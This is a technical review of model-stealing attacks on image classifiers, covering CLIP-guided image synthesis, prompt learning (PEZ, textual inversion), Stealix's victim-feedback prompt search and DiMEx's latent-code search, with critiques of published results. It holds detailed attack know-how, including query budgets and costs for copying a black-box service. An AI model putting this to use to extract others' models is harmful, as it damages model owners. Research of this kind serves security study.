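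Some images that score well aren't recognisable. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) compared ten famous paintings with their titles. Each painting had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with its own title. One artificial image that looked like none of the paintings scored about 0.54 with all ten titles, so it has a lower matching loss for each title than the painting itself.

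With an ordinary CLIP, an optimiser can probably lower the matching loss a good deal through details that nobody would notice. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports a test in which CLIP's vectors decide which of two pictures looks more like a third. One version of CLIP was right 87.2% of the time, but never after changes of at most 4 levels out of 255 per colour value, chosen to mislead it. A version retrained to resist such changes was still right 74.3% of the time.

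The shared embedding space is part of the problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that CLIP's image and text vectors occupy two separate regions, and called the distance between them the modality gap. All the vectors have length 1, and for 5,000 captioned photographs the average image vector and the average text vector were 0.82 apart. Within each region, the vectors lie close together. Pairs of random photographs had an average cosine of 0.47 in CLIP's image encoder, while Freiberger and colleagues give about 0.3 for a picture and a fitting caption. A photograph of a dog may therefore be closer to a photograph of a truck than to the words "a photo of a dog".

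The gap does not necessarily harm classification, which only compares the scores of different captions for the same picture. Adding 0.5 to all three cosines in the earlier example of dog, cat and truck would leave CLIP's probabilities unchanged. Matching, however, means raising the cosine as far as possible, which moves the picture's vector towards the text region and away from the vectors of real photographs.

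Researchers disagree about the cause of the gap. Liang and colleagues attribute it to the two encoders' random starting weights and argue that contrastive training then preserves it. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained them on handwritten digits. A gap still appeared when the scale $s$ in the contrastive loss was high, as it is in CLIP. They attribute the gap to the loss, which can separate mismatched pairs by moving the two whole regions apart. Their modified loss also contrasts images with images and texts with texts. When they continued CLIP's training with it, the gap shrank and zero-shot classification improved on all four benchmarks, compared with the standard loss.

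An attacker with an ordinary CLIP could try to close the gap by shifting its vectors, but *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites experiments in which doing so made CLIP worse at other tasks. However, Freiberger and colleagues found that reducing the gap made their fooling images less effective. That is encouraging for matching images to text, but it doesn't show that the resulting images would train a better copy of the classifier.

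*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) trains a model, called a prior, to generate possible image vectors for a caption, and a decoder to turn an image vector into a picture. The target is then a generated image vector instead of the text vector, and one caption can lead to many image vectors. However, this method requires training two additional models.

### Varying the text

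It is easier to vary the text, because every new sentence provides a new target. Chen et al. and Wei et al. developed this idea for knowledge distillation, in which a small student model learns to reproduce the answers of a larger teacher model. Both use CLIP itself as the teacher rather than copying a separate black-box classifier.

Chen and colleagues start with the prompt "A {class}" and compare three ways of adding a style to it:

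- Mix-Prompt takes two styles from a list of 86, such as "watercolours" and "mosaic", and blends the text vectors of the two resulting prompts in random proportions.
- Random-Prompt puts a random vector where the style word would go, which makes it a soft prompt. The vectors vary about ten times as widely as those of CLIP's real tokens.
- Contrastive-Prompt starts with such a random vector and adjusts it until the prompt differs from the others.

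Contrastive-Prompt uses the same kind of loss that trained CLIP, but compares prompts with prompts:

$$L_{\text{style}}=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(T,T^{+})/\tau}}{\sum_{b}e^{\cos(T,T_b)/\tau}}$$

Here $T$ is the text vector of the prompt, and the $T_b$ are the vectors of other prompts, including 2,048 earlier ones. $T^{+}$ is the vector of the same prompt after shuffling the letters of the phrase "in the style of", and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how strongly differences in cosine similarity affect the loss. Lowering the loss moves $T$ away from the other prompts while keeping it close to $T^{+}$. The class name stays in the prompt, so the prompts should differ in style but not in class.

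Chen and colleagues generated 3,000 images per class and trained a ResNet-18 on CLIP's outputs for them. They tested it on PACS, which has seven classes in four styles, and on VisDA, which has twelve classes in synthetic and real images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test pictures | CLIP itself | Plain prompt | Mix-Prompt | Random-Prompt | Contrastive-Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
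| PACS, photographs | 99.5 | 86.2 | 90.2 | 91.3 | 93.4 |
| PACS, paintings | 95.6 | 51.2 | 72.3 | 69.3 | 79.7 |
| PACS, cartoons | 97.4 | 48.6 | 78.2 | 77.3 | 80.4 |
| PACS, sketches | 84.1 | 25.3 | 50.1 | 38.2 | 52.8 |
| VisDA, synthetic | 85.7 | 70.0 | 69.9 | 68.9 | 70.1 |
| VisDA, real | 82.1 | 65.6 | 69.2 | 67.6 | 70.5 |

Across PACS, Contrastive-Prompt raised average accuracy from 52.8% to 76.6%. But PACS tests whether a model recognises the same class in different styles, which is what varied styles should teach. On photographs, which many victim models classify, the gain was 7 points. On VisDA's synthetic pictures, average accuracy hardly changed, though accuracy on people rose from 65% to 79% and accuracy on skateboards fell from 39% to 27%.

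Mix-Prompt's list of styles also included some information about the test. Chen and colleagues left out the names of the four PACS styles but kept the similar terms "drawing", "comic" and "oil paints". Contrastive-Prompt did better than Mix-Prompt without using the list.

Wei and colleagues use a shorter style dictionary of 16 terms, including "photo", "realistic" and "illustration". They chose terms that suit real-world scenes and don't introduce extra objects. They then adjust the style vectors with a contrastive loss, as Chen and colleagues do. On Caltech-101, a set of 101 object classes, their dictionary led to 61.3% accuracy. A different set of 16 styles led to 58.0%, which is worse than the 59.6% they got from the plain prompt with no styles. Lists of 50 and 86 styles both gave just under 61%, so a longer list helps only up to a point.

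Styles can also change what a picture shows. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, a stylised skyscraper could pass for a mountain or a cloud. Their class-consistency step therefore compares the picture's vector $u$ with the text vectors $v_k$ of all the classes in the task, and adds a second loss for the intended class $y$:

$$L_{\text{class}}=-\log\frac{e^{u\cdot v_y}}{\sum_k e^{u\cdot v_k}}$$

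Like the matching loss, this loss pulls the picture towards its own class, but it also pushes the picture away from the other classes. It therefore rises when a picture of a skyscraper begins to resemble a mountain.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on Caltech-101 and on ImageNet's thousand classes split into ten groups. Average accuracy was 60.6% with the plain prompt, 64.2% with styles and 64.8% with styles and the consistency step, so most of the gain came from the styles. Without styles, the consistency step lowered accuracy to 60.4%, perhaps because it made the pictures even more alike. CLIP itself reached 85.7%.

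The paper's headline figure is a 9.33% improvement over earlier methods on twelve tasks. This is the percentage-point difference between 64.59% and 55.26%, though the detailed comparison covers eleven tasks, ten of them parts of ImageNet. The earlier methods did not use text. They recover pictures from a classifier partly by matching the feature averages stored in its BatchNorm layers, which standardise features inside the network. With CLIP, those averages mostly led to pictures of faces, and the earlier methods reached less than 8%. Their best result with an ImageNet-trained teacher was 55.26%. The relevant figure for the value of varying the text is the 4.2-point gain over the plain prompt.

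### From distilling CLIP to copying a victim

Wei and colleagues ask whether one can "steal" compact models from CLIP, but their task is much easier than attacking a black-box service because CLIP both guides the creation of the pictures and labels them. A picture adjusted to match "dog" in CLIP's embedding space will usually get a high dog score from CLIP, even if it looks odd, but a separate victim may classify it as a frog. CLIP's outputs are also free and detailed. Wei and colleagues make 64 pictures per class, which would require 6,400 queries for a victim with 100 classes. Chen and colleagues make 3,000 per class, which would require 21,000 queries for the seven classes of PACS. The accuracies in the two papers therefore don't indicate how well the same pictures would work against a victim.

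An attacker can still use the methods for varying the text, because they need only CLIP and the class names. The attacker can add style words to the prompts of any text-to-image model, including the faster ones in the previous section. The styles should suit the victim, since sketches would probably waste queries if the victim classifies only photographs. When filtering pictures with CLIP, the attacker can also compare each picture with all the class prompts instead of only its own. But this might remove pictures near the victim's class boundaries, where its outputs are most informative.

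The student's performance also depends on the labels. Wei and colleagues' student averaged 57.8% when trained on the intended class names alone, and 63.6% with CLIP's soft labels for the same kind of pictures. A victim's soft labels could plausibly bring a similar gain.

Varying the style cannot fix a prompt that CLIP matches to the wrong images. On 102 kinds of flower, with names such as "globe-flower" and "balloon flower", text matching gave 15.8% accuracy. Adding real example pictures as targets raised it to 74.7%. Some of this gain may come from image targets lying on the image side of the modality gap, but the examples also add so much information about the flowers that the result does not isolate this effect.

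### Feeding class names into a generator

One can train a generator that takes the text vector of a class name as its input, instead of optimising each image separately. *NAYER* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2023) does this for data-free distillation, where the teacher's training images are unavailable. The teacher is an ordinary image classifier, so the task is closer to model stealing than distilling CLIP is.

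The method encodes a prompt such as "a class of a dog" once and stores the vector. A small layer transforms the vector, and the generator turns the result into a picture. The generator is trained to make pictures that the teacher assigns to the intended class, that produce different outputs from the student and the teacher, and that have feature averages close to those stored in the teacher's BatchNorm layers. The student then trains on the pictures and the teacher's outputs.

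A fixed text vector always gives the same picture, so the generator needs a source of randomness. Tran and colleagues compared several inputs on CIFAR-10 with a teacher that was 94.9% accurate. They measured diversity as the average distance between the features of new and earlier pictures.

| Input to the generator | Diversity | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.137 | 90.1% |
| Class-name vector | 0.016 | 13.5% |
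| Class-name vector joined to random noise | 0.013 | 13.3% |
| Class-name vector through a small layer with new random weights each round | 0.139 | 93.5% |

Joining noise to the class-name vector didn't help, because the generator weighted the name so heavily that the noise had almost no effect. As in the collapse of VQGAN-CLIP, one text vector leads to very similar pictures unless something makes them differ. Resetting the small layer worked because each new set of random weights transforms the same name differently.

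The meaning of the class names contributed surprisingly little to accuracy. When Tran and colleagues replaced each name with a number, as in "a photo of a 3", accuracy with longer training fell only from 94.1% to 93.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 71.7% to 71.1% on CIFAR-100. Two text encoders that had not learned from images did almost as well as CLIP's, coming within 0.2 points on CIFAR-100. *NAYER* is therefore weak evidence that a generator benefits from CLIP's link between text and images, though it is good evidence for adding randomness in the right place.

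An attacker could not run *NAYER* unmodified against an online service, because the generator learns from gradients that pass through the teacher, and the BatchNorm averages are also inside the teacher. They could try to estimate the gradients with queries, as DFME does, but that approach collapsed once the victim returned only hard labels. Tran and colleagues mention model stealing as a possible future use.

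No black-box version appears to have followed in 2025 or 2026. There also seems to be no published experiment that tests these methods directly as model-stealing attacks, by sending VQGAN-CLIP pictures to a separate victim model and comparing plain with varied prompts at the same query budget.

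## The case for learning prompts from the victim's answers

With fixed templates, style words and CLIP filters, the victim model's answers don't affect how prompts are worded. Zhuang and colleagues argue that they should, because the copy has to learn what the victim recognises as a class, and a person's description of the class may not capture that.

*Stealix* illustrates this with a victim trained on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite photographs in ten classes. InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images, stood in for a person writing prompts. It was given a class name and one real image from the class, and asked for a prompt that would produce similar images. For the class "Residential", it wrote "an aerial view of a residential area", which sounds right. But the victim assigned only 8.8% of the resulting images to that class, compared with 71.0% for a prompt learned by the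 paper's method. Across all ten classes, the averages were 41.0% for InstructBLIP's prompts and 73.7% for the learned ones.

This comparison puts the imagined person at a disadvantage. InstructBLIP generated its prompts without access to any of the victim's answers, while *Stealix* tried dozens of prompts per class and had access to the answers to each. A person who saw the victim reject nine images out of ten would presumably try another wording. The result is therefore better evidence for using feedback than for the claim that human descriptions fall short.

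Zhuang and colleagues also say that some words in the learned prompts, such as "jungle" for forest and "bahamas" for water, reflect details of the victim's classes that a person might overlook. They may be right, but the prompts also contain many stray tokens, and a word in a prompt can have little effect on the images.

Zhuang and colleagues give the attacker one real image per class, which they call the seed. They exclude class names because a name can happen to be a good prompt, and they want to test an attacker without that advantage. They imagine the attacker as a competitor with a little data of its own. The attacker also has to know which of the victim's classes each seed belongs to, which takes one query per class on top of the stated query budget.

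### Learning a prompt instead of writing it

*Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduced prompt learning for models like CLIP. Its method, CoOp, improves CLIP as a classifier by replacing the words "a photo of a" with trainable vectors, usually 16, and keeping the class name. Each vector has 512 numbers, like CLIP's token vectors. To train this soft prompt, CoOp uses it to classify a few labelled images and adjusts the vectors to lower the cross-entropy loss, while CLIP's weights stay fixed.

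With 16 labelled images per class, CoOp beat handwritten prompts by about 15 percentage points on average over eleven datasets. The gain was just under 5 points on ImageNet but over 45 on EuroSAT, even though the handwritten EuroSAT prompt already included "a centered satellite photo of". Wording therefore seems to matter most for specialised images, which fits the argument for *Stealix*. Zhou and colleagues also looked up the real words closest to the learned vectors. For pet breeds these included "fluffy" and "paw", but the full sequences made no sense.

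CoOp would not suit this attack, because it needs class names and learns only to tell classes apart. A prompt for an image generator has to describe how the whole image should look. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about an earlier method that learned a new word for an object by separating it from other objects. Images generated from such words lacked many details of the object.

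Their own method, textual inversion, learns the word through the generator. It adds one invented word to the vocabulary and searches for the vector $v$ that makes the generator reproduce three to five example images. The generator's weights stay fixed. The search takes an example's latent code, adds known noise $\epsilon$ to get $z_t$, and asks the generator to estimate that noise while reading a sentence $y_v$ such as "a photo of" followed by the new word:

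$$v^*=\arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert\,\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,\,t,\,c(y_v)\big)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $t$ is the noise level, $c$ is the text encoder and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoising network. The better the new word describes the examples, the more accurately the network can estimate the noise. The method takes a lot of computation because each search runs for 5,000 steps, and every step needs a gradient through the whole generator.

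Gal and colleagues also compared their learned words with human descriptions. They showed people four photographs of an object and asked for a caption from which an artist could recreate it. Images generated from these captions kept the object's main features but lost finer ones, such as the colour pattern on a teapot. This supports the view that descriptions leave out details. But a teapot classifier probably doesn't depend on the pattern of one pot, so the lost details may not matter to an attacker.

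In *Effective Data Augmentation With Diffusion Models* (2023), Trabucco, Doherty and colleagues use textual inversion to make more training images when there are too few. Their method, DA-Fusion, learns one new word per class from a handful of labelled images. To make a new image, it adds a random amount of noise to a real one, then uses the generator to remove the noise, guided by the prompt "a photo of a" followed by the new word. More noise makes the result less like the original. One of their tests used drone photographs of leafy spurge, an invasive weed that Stable Diffusion could not generate from its name. Some later methods also fine-tune the generator, according to *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026).

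Zhuang and colleagues turned DA-Fusion into an attack for comparison. They learned each word from a single seed image, then generated images with the maximum amount of noise, so the seed influenced them almost only through the word. They labelled the generated images with the victim's answers but never used those answers to change the word. One seed for the class "dining table" showed a crowded scene, and DA-Fusion learned to generate the people, because a single image doesn't show which of its contents defines the class.

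### From CLIP to a separate generator

A hard prompt consists of real tokens, so the attacker can type it into any generator that accepts text. Finding a good one is difficult because CLIP's vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about $10^{75}$ prompts of 16 tokens. Gradient descent can't search them directly, since it moves in small steps and tokens are discrete.

One could learn a soft prompt and replace each vector with the nearest real token at the end, but this makes the prompt much worse. Rounding to real tokens after every step avoids this, but the search can get stuck. Suppose a token's vector were a single number, with one token at 0 and a better one at 1. A search that starts at 0 and takes steps of 0.1 towards 1 would round back to 0 every time.

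*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) avoids this with a method called PEZ, which keeps an unrounded soft prompt throughout. At each step, PEZ rounds a copy to the nearest tokens, computes the gradient for that copy, and applies it to the soft prompt. Small steps therefore accumulate until they change a token. In the example, an unrounded value of 0.3 rounds to 0. The gradient at 0 moves the unrounded value to 0.4, then 0.5, then 0.6, which rounds to 1.

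PEZ describes an image by adjusting a prompt to lower the cosine distance ($1-\cos$) between CLIP's vectors for the prompt and the image. It needs gradients only through CLIP's text encoder, so it takes much less compute than textual inversion. The real words in its prompts are often relevant, such as "campfire" and "milkyway" for a picture of a campfire under the stars. PEZ is still used as a baseline, for instance in *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026).

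Wen and colleagues tested whether such prompts work in Stable Diffusion 2. They searched for prompts using the version of OpenCLIP that has the same text encoder as Stable Diffusion 2, generated images from the prompts, and used a larger CLIP model to measure how similar the generated images were to the originals. All the learned prompts in the table have eight tokens or vectors.

| Original images | Hard prompt (PEZ) | Soft prompt |
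|---|---|---|
| LAION (varied internet images) | 0.697 | 0.408 |
| MS COCO (everyday photographs) | 0.674 | 0.420 |
| Celeb-A (celebrity portraits) | 0.602 | 0.451 |
| Lexica.art (AI-generated paintings) | 0.711 | 0.554 |

A likely reason for the gap is that the search checks only CLIP's summary vector. Soft prompts use unconstrained vectors, which can produce a good summary vector from token vectors unlike any the generator was trained on. Using real tokens limits how far the token vectors can differ from those in training. Soft prompts usually fail to transfer because two models use different vectors for the same words, or even vectors of different lengths, but that can't explain the gap here because the text encoder was the same.

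They limit it only partly. Longer prompts always matched the original better in CLIP, but the generated images stopped improving beyond about 16 tokens. Zhuang and colleagues also use 16 tokens, which did slightly better than 4 or 32 in their test.

Readable prompts can work about as well. CLIP Interrogator, which captions an image and adds matching phrases from a large collection, scored 0.707 on the LAION images, though it used up to 77 tokens. PEZ has an advantage for an attacker because it is a numerical search, so the attacker can add other goals to its loss.

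### Pulling towards accepted images and away from rejected ones

*Stealix* adds the victim's answers. For a class $c$, it works with three images:

- the seed, which is real and which the victim assigns to $c$
- a positive image, which is generated and which the victim also assigns to $c$
- a negative image, which *Stealix* generated for $c$ but the victim assigned to another class.

Write $I(x)$ for CLIP's vector of an image, $T(p)$ for its vector of the prompt, and $V(x)$ for the victim's top class. *Stealix* runs the PEZ search with this loss, added up over the three images:

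$$L(p)=\sum_{x}\begin{cases}1-\cos\big(I(x),T(p)\big) & \text{if } V(x)=c\\[4pt] \max\big(0,\ \cos(I(x),T(p))\big) & \text{if } V(x)\neq c\end{cases}$$

The first line pulls the prompt towards the seed and the positive image, and the second pushes it away from the negative one. Let $s$, $a$, $r$ and $t$ be the unit vectors of the seed image, positive image, negative image and prompt. As long as the prompt still resembles the negative image, the loss equals $2-t\cdot(s+a-r)$, so minimizing it moves $t$ towards the direction of $s+a-r$. This sum counts whatever the seed shares with the positive image twice and cancels whatever it shares with the negative image.

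Zhuang and colleagues show the effect on a victim trained on PASCAL VOC, with each photograph labeled by its largest object. The seed image for "person" also showed a prominent dog. The first prompt contained "beagle" and "collie", so the generator drew dogs, and the victim assigned none of the images to "person". *Stealix* then used one of the dog images as the negative example. The next prompt was still mostly gibberish but had no dog words, and the victim assigned every image to "person".

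A simplified calculation shows why the search went wrong at first and how one rejected image could correct it. Suppose vectors had only two coordinates, one for "person" and one for "dog". The seed is (0.6, 0.8), since the dog dominates, and the rejected image is (0, 1), since it matches only "dog". There is no positive image yet.

| What the prompt describes | Prompt vector | Loss with the seed alone | Loss with the rejected image added |
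|---|---|---|---|
| Person and dog, as in the seed | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Dog only | (0, 1) | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Person only | (1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With the seed alone, a prompt for a dog fits better than a prompt for a person, but the person prompt has the lowest loss once the rejected image is added. The maximum in the formula keeps the search from going past "no dog" to the opposite of a dog, a direction that has no clear meaning and would lose some similarity to the seed.

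### Scoring prompts and combining images

One rejected image doesn't always lead to a good prompt, so *Stealix* tries many combinations and keeps the more promising ones. It scores each prompt by its prompt consistency:

$$\mathrm{PC}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[V(x_i)=c\big]$$

Here $M$, which Zhuang and colleagues set to 10, is the number of images generated from the prompt, and the bracket equals 1 if the victim answers $c$ and 0 otherwise. If the victim assigns seven of the ten images to "person", the score is 0.7. The formula uses only the top class, so the search works just as well with hard labels, which ruined DFME's estimates of the slope.

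The search is a genetic algorithm, a method that improves a group of candidates by selecting, combining and randomly changing them. The candidates are sets of three images, or triplets, and there are ten of them for each class. Each round, or generation, goes as follows:

1. Find a prompt for each triplet with the loss above, starting from random tokens.
2. Generate ten images from each prompt and send them to the victim.
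3. Give each triplet its prompt's score, and store the new images as positives or negatives.
4. Build ten triplets for the next round.

The best triplet goes straight into the next round. To choose parents for the other nine, *Stealix* makes five random draws of five triplets each and picks the highest-scoring triplet from each draw. If the five triplets in a draw are all different, the best triplet has a 50% chance of being picked, and the four worst cannot be picked. Each new triplet is then made by crossover, which combines images from two parents, for instance the positive image of one and the negative image of the other.

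In the last step, mutation, each image has a 0.6 probability of being replaced by a random stored image of the same kind. Each class has only one seed, so mutation changes only the positive and negative images. A new triplet keeps both of the ones it inherited with a probability of about 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Most new triplets therefore contain at least one new image, so the method explores much more than it refines.

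*Stealix* keeps the best triplet's images for the next round, but not its prompt. It starts again from random tokens, finds a new prompt for the same images, and scores it on ten new pictures. This gives more variety than reusing the old prompt, but it can lose an excellent one.

### What 500 queries per class allow

Zhuang and colleagues mainly test a budget of 500 queries per class. At 10 images per prompt, that allows 50 prompts per class, or five rounds of ten. For a victim with ten classes, the attacker needs 500 prompts in total.

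Scoring takes no extra queries, because every image sent for scoring is also used to train the attacker model, including rejected images, which Ye and colleagues throw away.

Weak prompts still use up the query budget. If the victim accepts only 20% of the images in the first round, the attacker has used 100 queries on "person" and has 20 pictures of that class. The copy may learn something about dogs or sofas from the other 80, but those classes have their own budgets.

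The first round also uses no feedback. There are no positive or negative images yet, so all ten triplets contain only the seed, and their prompts differ only because each search starts from different random tokens. The victim's answers can therefore influence at most 400 of the 500 images. With 100 or fewer queries per class, the answers influence none of the images, and *Stealix* is the same as running PEZ on the seed.

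Using more images per prompt makes each prompt's score more precise but leaves fewer queries for other prompts. If the victim would accept a share $q$ of all the images a prompt could produce, a score from $M$ images has a standard error of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/M}$. For $q=0.5$ and $M=10$, this is about 0.16. The table shows how other choices of $M$ would divide the same 500 queries.

| Images per prompt | Prompts per class | Rounds of ten prompts | Standard error at a true share of 0.5 |
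|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 10 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 50 | 5 | 0.16 |
| 25 | 20 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 10 | 1 | 0.07 |

With 50 images per prompt, each prompt's score would be fairly reliable, but the budget would run out after the first round, before the attacker could use the scores.

With ten images, luck has a large effect. A prompt with a true share of 0.5 scores 0.3 or less, or 0.7 or more, about a third of the time. It scores higher than a prompt with a true share of 0.7 about one time in eight, and ties with it about as often. Among ten prompts that all have a true share of 0.5, the highest score averages 0.74. Selection will therefore often favour a triplet whose prompt was just lucky. Scoring the best triplet again in the next round limits the damage, because a lucky score then lasts for only one round.

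The same effect may inflate some of the published scores. Zhuang and colleagues report *Stealix*'s best prompt consistency across different budgets, but for fixed prompts they measure it over 500 images per class. If any of the best values come from only a few images, part of the difference is luck. Luck probably does not explain all of it, since *Stealix* also produced more accurate copies, including in the comparison with InstructBLIP.

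The search also takes time. Zhuang and colleagues shortened it from 5,000 steps to 500, which cut the time per prompt on EuroSAT from about three minutes to 18 seconds. At that speed, 500 prompts take 2.5 hours instead of 25. The whole attack took 6.3 hours on one graphics card, while the same number of images from a fixed class-name prompt took 3.3 hours.

The price of the queries and the time needed to find the prompts both grow with the number of classes. For a victim that recognises 200 bird species, 500 queries per class add up to 100,000, which would cost 100 to 200 dollars at the prices in *Knockoff Nets*. Finding the prompts would take about 50 hours. Both are manageable, but 20,000 of the queries would be used in the first round, before any feedback has an effect.

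### Whether prompt consistency is the right goal

*Stealix* assumes that if the victim assigns a prompt's images to the intended class, those images resemble the victim's training data. Zhuang and colleagues tested this with 150 scores per class. For each prompt, they averaged the feature vectors of its images and measured the distance to the average for the victim's real images. Higher scores were associated with smaller distances on all four victims. The rank correlation, which is −1 when one quantity always falls as the other rises, was −0.63 on EuroSAT, −0.64 on PASCAL, −0.73 on CIFAR-10 and −0.88 on DomainNet.

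This evidence is partly circular because the feature vectors came from the victim, just before its final layer. That layer turns the features into the answer, so images that get the same answer tend to have similar features, whether or not they look alike. A separate network would have given a more independent measure of similarity.

Another of their tests avoids this problem. For each victim, they trained one copy on images from a high-scoring prompt and another on the same number of images from a lower-scoring one, using only accepted images. The high-scoring prompt produced the more accurate copy for all four victims. Its images were evidently better in some way that the victim's top class alone did not show.

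Meaningless images can still earn a high score, because a classifier has to choose one of its classes for every image. For example, the victim might label green texture "forest" every time, which would give a perfect score. The risk is greatest when the victim has only two classes, because almost any image then has a fair chance of being accepted. Similarity to the seed and the generator's tendency to draw recognisable things both help against this.

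The second fault is a lack of variety, since a prompt that produces nearly the same picture ten times can score 1.0. *Stealix* gets variety from changing the triplets and the starting tokens, and its images covered more of the victim's real data than those from fixed prompts. But every triplet for a class contains the same seed, and every positive image comes from a prompt that also started from that seed. If the seed is a photograph and the victim also recognises sketches of the class, the search can find sketches only by chance.

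Some later attacks use the victim's answers for purposes other than learning prompts. *StolenLoRA* (2025) attacks victims made by adding a small set of trained weights to a public model. A language model writes many detailed prompts for each class name, and the generator makes one image from each prompt. This varies the wording without a search, but it requires the class names. The attacker then uses the victim's answers to choose further queries and improve the labels, without changing the prompts.

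*DiMEx* (2026) uses the victim's answers to search an image generator's latent codes instead of its prompts. It looks for images on which the victim is uncertain, which is nearly the opposite of aiming for prompt consistency. *Stealix* favours prompts whose images the victim reliably accepts, but those images may lie far from the class boundaries, which the copy also has to learn.

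## The case against prompts: searching the generator or choosing real images

A prompt can specify a class, but not how difficult the image will be for a particular classifier. "A photo of a cat" mostly produces obvious cats, and no wording reliably produces an image that the victim scores as half cat and half dog. Two approaches don't use prompts at all. *DiMEx* searches latent codes instead, and in E3, Zhu and colleagues query the victim with real photographs.

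### Searching latent codes

*DiMEx* is a response to the slow start of attacks like DFME, whose generators produce only noise for the first few thousand queries. Stable Diffusion can draw recognisable things from the first query. The attacker leaves its weights unchanged and looks for a latent code $z$ whose picture $G(z)$ gives the victim's answer the highest entropy:

$$H(z)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}V_k(G(z))\,\log V_k(G(z))$$

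Entropy measures how evenly the victim divides its probability among the classes. With natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11. Probabilities of 0.70 for dog, 0.25 for cat and 0.05 for horse have an entropy of 0.75, and three equal probabilities have an entropy of 1.10, the maximum for three classes. High entropy suggests that the picture lies near a boundary between classes, where the victim's answers are most useful for training the copy.

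A latent code in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, and the attacker can't compute how changing them would affect the victim's answer. Bayesian optimisation can search without gradients, but it works poorly with so many variables. *DiMEx* therefore uses a variant called REMBO (random embedding Bayesian optimisation). The attacker draws a random matrix $A$ once and searches only over short vectors $\theta$, which the matrix turns into latent codes, $z=A\theta$. If $\theta$ had 20 numbers, the search would cover a 20-dimensional slice of the full space. The search can succeed only if its slice contains codes for suitable pictures.

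Each round of the search has four steps:

1. A statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the entropy at untried values of $\theta$ from the entropies measured so far, with a margin of error for each prediction.
2. The attacker picks a promising $\theta$. One common rule adds the margin to the prediction. A point next to a good earlier one might score 1.4 + 0.1 = 1.5, and a point in an unexplored region 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, so the attacker would try the unexplored region.
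3. The attacker adds small random noise to the chosen latent code several times, turns the results into a cloud of similar pictures, and sends them to the victim.
4. The pictures and answers become training data for the copy, and the entropy at the chosen point goes into the statistical model.

The copy learns from each cloud how the victim's answer changes around a point, but with ten pictures per cloud, 2,000 queries cover only 200 points. The attack may need slightly more queries than this, because step 4 needs the entropy of the central picture, which the attacker supposedly never sends. Getting it would take one more query per cloud.

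The experiments used ResNet-34 victims and ResNet-18 copies. The table shows the percentage agreement between copy and victim with hard labels, and budgets are totals. The best rival is the highest-scoring of Knockoff Nets, DFME and BESA, an attack originally designed for copying encoders.

| Victim's images | Search, 2,000 queries | Best rival | Search, 10,000 | Best rival | Search, 100,000 | Best rival |
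|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 52.1 | 45.2 | 81.5 | 78.5 | 92.4 | 94.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.5 | 35.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 | 83.1 | 85.2 |
| GTSRB (43 traffic signs) | 55.4 | 44.5 | 86.3 | 84.2 | 96.1 | 97.2 |
| STL-10 (ten classes, 96 by 96 pixels) | 45.2 | 41.5 | 71.4 | 62.1 | 80.8 | 82.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 45.0 | 35.0 | 59.4 | 55.0 |

The latent search led on all five datasets at the two smaller budgets, but at 100,000 queries it led only on CIFAR-100. Its headline result is 52.1% agreement with the victim on SVHN, compared with 45.2% for Knockoff Nets and 16.5 points above DFME. That copy still differs from the victim on almost half of the test images.

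The DFME results in *DiMEx* look suspiciously good. DFME reached 85.2% agreement on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 hard-label queries, while Zhuang and colleagues got only 23.7% accuracy from it with 20 million. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, got 12.4% with 250,000. On SVHN, they got 20.2%, compared with 94.1% agreement in *DiMEx*. Accuracy and agreement are different measures, but they stay fairly close when the victim is accurate. An unusually strong DFME does not inflate the latent search's lead, but it suggests that something in the set-up made copying easier than usual, which could have raised all the scores.

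The comparison also lacks the most important test here, which would use the same number of Stable Diffusion pictures without the search, generated from either random latent codes or class-name prompts. The lead may therefore come from Stable Diffusion itself rather than the search. The example pictures for SVHN support this possibility, because they already look like digits at the first step, before the victim model has returned any output. The search can't have caused this, so the generator probably received some information about the task, perhaps in a prompt, though *DiMEx* doesn't mention one.

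### Why hard labels break the search

*DiMEx* assumes a victim that returns only hard labels. A hard label puts all the probability on one class, so its entropy is always zero and every picture gets the same score, however close it is to a boundary. With no variation in the scores, the Gaussian process can't guide the search, which can only spread its attempts over the slice.

The hard-label results must therefore have another explanation. The search may have used soft labels, with hard labels used only to train the copy. In that case, the results overstate what an attacker could do against a service that returns only hard labels. Or the search may have had no effect, and the results show what undirected Stable Diffusion images can achieve.

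A third possibility is that the entropy came from the cloud of similar pictures. If the victim labels five of ten pictures as cats, three as dogs and two as frogs, those shares have an entropy of 1.03. This would work with hard labels and need no extra queries. *Stealix* also scores ten images by their top classes, but it would score ten cats higher than a mix. However, the published algorithm uses the entropy of the central picture, not the shares in the cloud.

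The results are consistent with both explanations. At 2,000 queries, soft labels helped the latent search more than they helped any rival on all five datasets. On CIFAR-10, they added 16.8 points to the latent search, compared with 5.8 to 8.4 for the others. This would make sense if the search worked only with soft labels. But soft labels are also most informative for pictures near a boundary, so a working search could produce the same pattern.

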